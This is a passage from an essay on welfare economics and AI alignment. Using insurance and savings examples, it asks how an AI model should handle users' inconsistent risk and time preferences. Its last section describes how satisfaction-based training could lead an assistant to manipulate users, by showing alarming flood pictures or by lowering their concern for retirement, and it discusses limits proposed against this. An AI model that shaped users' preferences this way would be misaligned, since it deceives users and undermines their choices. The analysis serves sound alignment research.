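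The rule's rankings never run in a circle, so it can't lead the assistant into the kind of trades in which Lichtenstein and Slovic's student lost 150 points a round. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule settles more cases than any other rule that never overrules a person's choice. For example, if the wording moved the user's price only from $93 to $96, the rule would give a clear answer at $100.

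For choices about delay, the rule can leave almost everything undecided. Suppose a person has β–δ preferences over days, with a β of 0.95 and a δ so close to 1 that we can ignore it. We can use Bernheim and Rangel's formula for this model to calculate how large a later reward must be before the person unambiguously chooses it over an immediate reward worth 1 unit of utility.

| Wait for the later reward | Utility it must exceed |
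|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.05 |
| 1 week | 1.43 |
| 30 days | 4.7 |
| 1 year | about 135 million |

For a wait of a year, the immediate reward is unambiguously better only if the later one is worth less than 1.05. The rule doesn't rank the two if the later reward is worth between 1.05 and 135 million.

The range is this wide because the rule counts every sequence of decisions the person might face. On the day before the reward arrives, they would accept 5% less to get it immediately. If they foresee this a day earlier, they would accept a further 5% less, and so on back to today. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

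They suggest narrowing the range by excluding some choices, such as those made by people who misunderstood their options. American visitors to Britain often look left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right, and nobody concludes that they want to be hit. The same reasoning would justify the assistant's ignoring answers from a user who had misread the question. It doesn't help with the deductible, because both wordings are accurate and the user understood both.

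Another suggestion is to count only choices that commit the person to a complete plan. The best plan is then the one the person prefers on the first day. Later selves can't overrule it because nobody can choose past consumption, so their choices never show how much they would give up to change what they have already consumed. If the first period is only a day, the result is close to steady discounting at δ, which the assistant could use to set a savings rate. But this method excludes step-by-step choices, which are where people give in to temptation, so it largely assumes that the initial plan should prevail.

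### Asking the person to reconsider

Perhaps the person should resolve the conflict. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply expected utility, himself gave the inconsistent answers to Allais's problem. He then imagined each choice as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, 89 of which paid the same whichever option he took. Without those tickets, both choices were between $500,000 and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the $500,000, so he changed his second answer and said he had corrected an error.

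Infante and colleagues reply that Savage had only added a third question and decided to trust his answer to it. Someone who trusted a different answer could have resolved the conflict the opposite way. Still, the assistant might reasonably defer to a user who has seen the conflict and resolved it either way.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people settle such conflicts. They explained six axioms using coloured circles in place of lotteries. One was transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Subjects could let an axiom determine a relevant choice or make the choice themselves, and they accepted the axioms about 85% of the time. They accepted deliberately absurd rules, such as the reverse of transitivity, only about 10% of the time, so most weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw.

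The subjects then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as those who hadn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflicts, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. They left the conflict as it was in just over a third of cases.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and reached nearly the opposite result. They dropped the absurd rules, which might have made the real axioms look better by comparison, and let everyone revise their answers, including people who had rejected an axiom at the start. They also chose lotteries that gave people a reason to break the axioms. In one pair, both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but the first offers a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first is plainly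 better on these numbers. But in one possible computer draw, the first lottery pays nothing and the second pays €30, and someone might choose the second to avoid that regret.

Herweg and colleagues counted a violation of an axiom as a mistake if the person corrected their choices and endorsed the axiom, and as intentional if the person kept their choices and rejected it. Nearly 70% of the violations that fitted one of these patterns were intentional, and intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every axiom except the one against choosing a plainly worse lottery. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, by contrast, people who resolved a conflict entirely in favor of either the axiom or their choices sided with the axiom nearly four times out of five.

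The two studies used different lotteries and counted different people, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But the gap suggests that the result of reflection depends on what people are shown when they reflect. Seeing an axiom draws attention to consistency, while seeing the lotteries side by side draws attention to regret. The constructed-preference view predicts this, because asking people to reconsider is another way of asking the question. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) propose using people's reconsidered choices as a better measure of how much risk they should take. That seems reasonable, provided the assistant gives the case for keeping the original choice as well as for changing it.

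### Is caution beyond curved utility a mistake?

A user may reflect carefully and remain more cautious than their utility curve implies. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that this can be rational. Under Buchak's theory, a gamble that pays y with probability p, and otherwise a smaller sum x, is worth

u(x) + r(p) × [u(y) − u(x)]

The person is sure of at least u(x), and r(p) is the weight they give to the chance of something better. If r(p) equals p, this is expected utility. If r(p) is p², the person gives the chance of improvement less weight than its probability.

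The formula resembles probability weighting, but Buchak interprets r differently. Someone with r(p) = p² who bets on a coin toss knows that the coin lands heads half the time, but cares more about how things go if they lose than if they win. Buchak argues that rational people must take suitable means to their ends, but may decide for themselves how far a good chance of doing well makes up for a chance of doing badly.

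Whether the assistant treats r as a bias affects what it should buy. Suppose the user's utility is linear and r(p) is p². The 10% chance of losing the $80 headphones then has a weight of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, so the $12 warranty is worth $15.20. The 5% chance of a claim on the house has a weight of 0.0975, so the lower deductible is worth about $73 a year. An assistant that treated r as a bias would instead use the average losses, $8 and $37.50, and would decline the warranty. If the insurer cut the extra premium for the lower deductible from $100 to $60, that assistant would still decline it, while one that followed r would accept.

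Richard Pettigrew argued in 2015 that expected utility can already allow for this caution if we include attitudes to risk in the description of the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 is worse than simply getting nothing, and once we count that difference, Allais's choices can be consistent. This moves the caution from r into u but doesn't make it a mistake, and the assistant should respect it either way.

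A more damaging objection concerns decisions made in steps. Someone with r(p) = p² and square-root utility prefers the certain $500,000 in Allais's first choice. But suppose they learn, before choosing, that the ticket is one of the 11 for which their choice matters. By the same formula, they now prefer the ten-in-eleven chance of $2.5 million, so they abandon their plan, much like the gym member. If they foresaw this, they would pay up to about $7,500 to avoid the information. Buchak accepts that a rational person may sometimes avoid free information. Critics, including R. A. Briggs, see such consequences as a reason to reject the theory.

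In a further objection, Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg argue in *Risk Writ Large* (2017) that it is hard to justify the familiar cautious choices with Buchak's theory once a person takes account of everything else at stake in their life. The background-risk result of Mu and colleagues supports this objection. Buchak's theory never favours a stochastically dominated option, so a user with enough uncertainty about their total wealth would have to accept the $100/$110 gamble. The theory therefore gives the assistant a better reason to respect caution about the house than caution about headphones. A user could insist on judging the headphones separately, but such narrow framing can leave people with dominated combinations of choices.

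### Is it a mistake to favour the near future?

Present bias, unlike steady discounting, leads people to make plans and then break them, so their own choices conflict. Some people pay for a binding commitment, which is evidence of which choice they want to count, though Bernheim and Rangel would point out that this choice is also made in advance. The assistant can at least offer the commitment and let the user decide.

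A person who discounts at a constant 3% a year never reverses a plan, so they can't be faulted for inconsistency, and they may endorse their discount rate however long they reflect. The usual argument against such discounting, which goes back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, is that a pleasure or pain isn't better or worse because of its date. Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan develop this argument in *Against Time Bias* (2015), treating a preference for the near future as arbitrary.

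One reply is that people may simply care more about some parts of their lives than others, and that this is no more irrational than caring more about music than food. Derek Parfit offered another in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A person at 70 may share few memories, plans or traits with the same person at 30, and Parfit argued that it can be reasonable to care less about a future self when these connections are weaker. This justifies less concern for a future self who has changed, but not for one who is merely further away in time.

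A discount rate can also include good reasons that have nothing to do with time itself, such as the chance of dying first. Suppose a δ of 0.97 combines a 1% annual chance of death with a 2% preference for the near future. Over thirty years, the full discount leaves later utility with a weight of 40%. If the assistant removed only the preference for the near future, the weight would be 74%, and the best savings rate could be much higher. I would not infer such a correction from the user's choices, because it comes from a view about what is good for people. -

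### One user or ten thousand

The right attitude to risk may also depend on whom the assistant represents. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), Thoma asks whether an artificial agent should represent each user or the designers and regulators who control many copies of it at once.

Suppose 10,000 households use the assistant, and their chances of a claim are independent. If it keeps the higher deductible for all of them, they save $1 million a year in premiums and pay about $375,000 more towards repairs. The standard deviation of the total is only about $16,000, so the group is practically certain to come out ahead. A designer who looks at the total has almost no reason to be cautious. But about 500 households will each have to find an extra $750, and they don't share in the others' savings. Each household faces the same risk as it would if nobody else used the assistant.

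When an AI agent chooses a household's insurance, the user's attitude to risk seems the right one to follow, because the user bears the loss. The case is harder when an agent's choices put other people at risk, as a self-driving car's do. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán ask how developers could calibrate agents to their users' attitudes to risk, and what limits to place on those attitudes, since an agent that copied a reckless user could be dangerous.

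### Roles in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that AI systems should stop using preferences as the target. They argue that preferences change and conflict across contexts, and that rational people need not maximise expected utility. Instead, AI systems would follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A system for one narrow task would follow the standards of that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

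A good financial adviser explains both the possible $1,000 bill and the $100 saving, checks that the client has understood, and doesn't exploit the order in which the client hears them. These duties apply whether or not the client has a stable preference. They would rule out some things a preference-learning assistant might do, such as choosing the wording that produces the answer it predicted.

But two conscientious advisers could follow all these duties and still recommend different deductibles. A role can also contain conflicts. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses may emphasise holistic care while physicians emphasise accurate diagnosis, though both accept the same principles of medical ethics. The assistant can use role standards to decide how to treat the user's conflicting answers, but it still needs information from the user to choose a policy.

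Robert Sugden, a critic of the idea of an inner rational agent, favours a standard that values people's opportunities without referring to the preferences behind their choices. People might want those who act for them to respect their choices even when they know those choices depend on context. This standard suits an assistant that presents options and carries out instructions, but it is less helpful for one that must act while its user is asleep.

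### When the assistant changes what the user wants

All these standards become harder to apply if the assistant influences the preferences it is meant to serve. Suppose its developers train it to maximise how satisfied users say they are with their insurance. With the savings wording, the user values the lower deductible at $60, so buying it for $100 would leave them $40 worse off by their own estimate. If the assistant first shows pictures of flooded kitchens, the user values it at $140, and the same purchase appears to leave them $40 better off. Training would therefore reinforce showing the pictures, even if nobody intended the assistant to manipulate users.

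The influence can also make a preference easier to satisfy. An assistant that manages a pension badly could improve its ratings by encouraging the user to care less about old age, since a smaller pension would then be enough.

Micah Carroll and colleagues model this problem by treating the reward function as something the system's actions can change. According to *Constructive Alignment*, their analysis shows that IRL favours the preferences people had when they demonstrated a task, while RLHF favours their judgements after interacting with the system. Carroll and colleagues also consider a cautious rule that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes, and in practice it might often be the only option that does.

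*Constructive Alignment* treats influence as unavoidable and proposes limits on it. One limit is that the person, looking back, should not be too dissatisfied with how things went. On its own, this would permit showing the user pictures of flooded kitchens, because the user who saw them is now glad to have the policy. The paper therefore also limits how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences compared with a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor.

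The baseline is difficult to choose if the user had no figure in mind before the assistant asked. Saying nothing isn't neutral either, because the old policy will renew automatically. A further rule, that the system must not make the user's factual beliefs less accurate, may be easier to apply. The assistant breaks this rule if the pictures lead the user to think floods are more common than they are. It can check by asking the user how likely a claim is.

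*Constructive Alignment* says that an assistant that remains unsure what the user wants should preserve the user's ability to choose later. A deductible comes up for renewal every year, so a wrong guess can usually be corrected within twelve months. Thirty years of saving too little are much harder to undo, which is a reason to lean towards saving more. Preserving choice is also a reason to keep some of the money in an account that the user can draw on before retirement.
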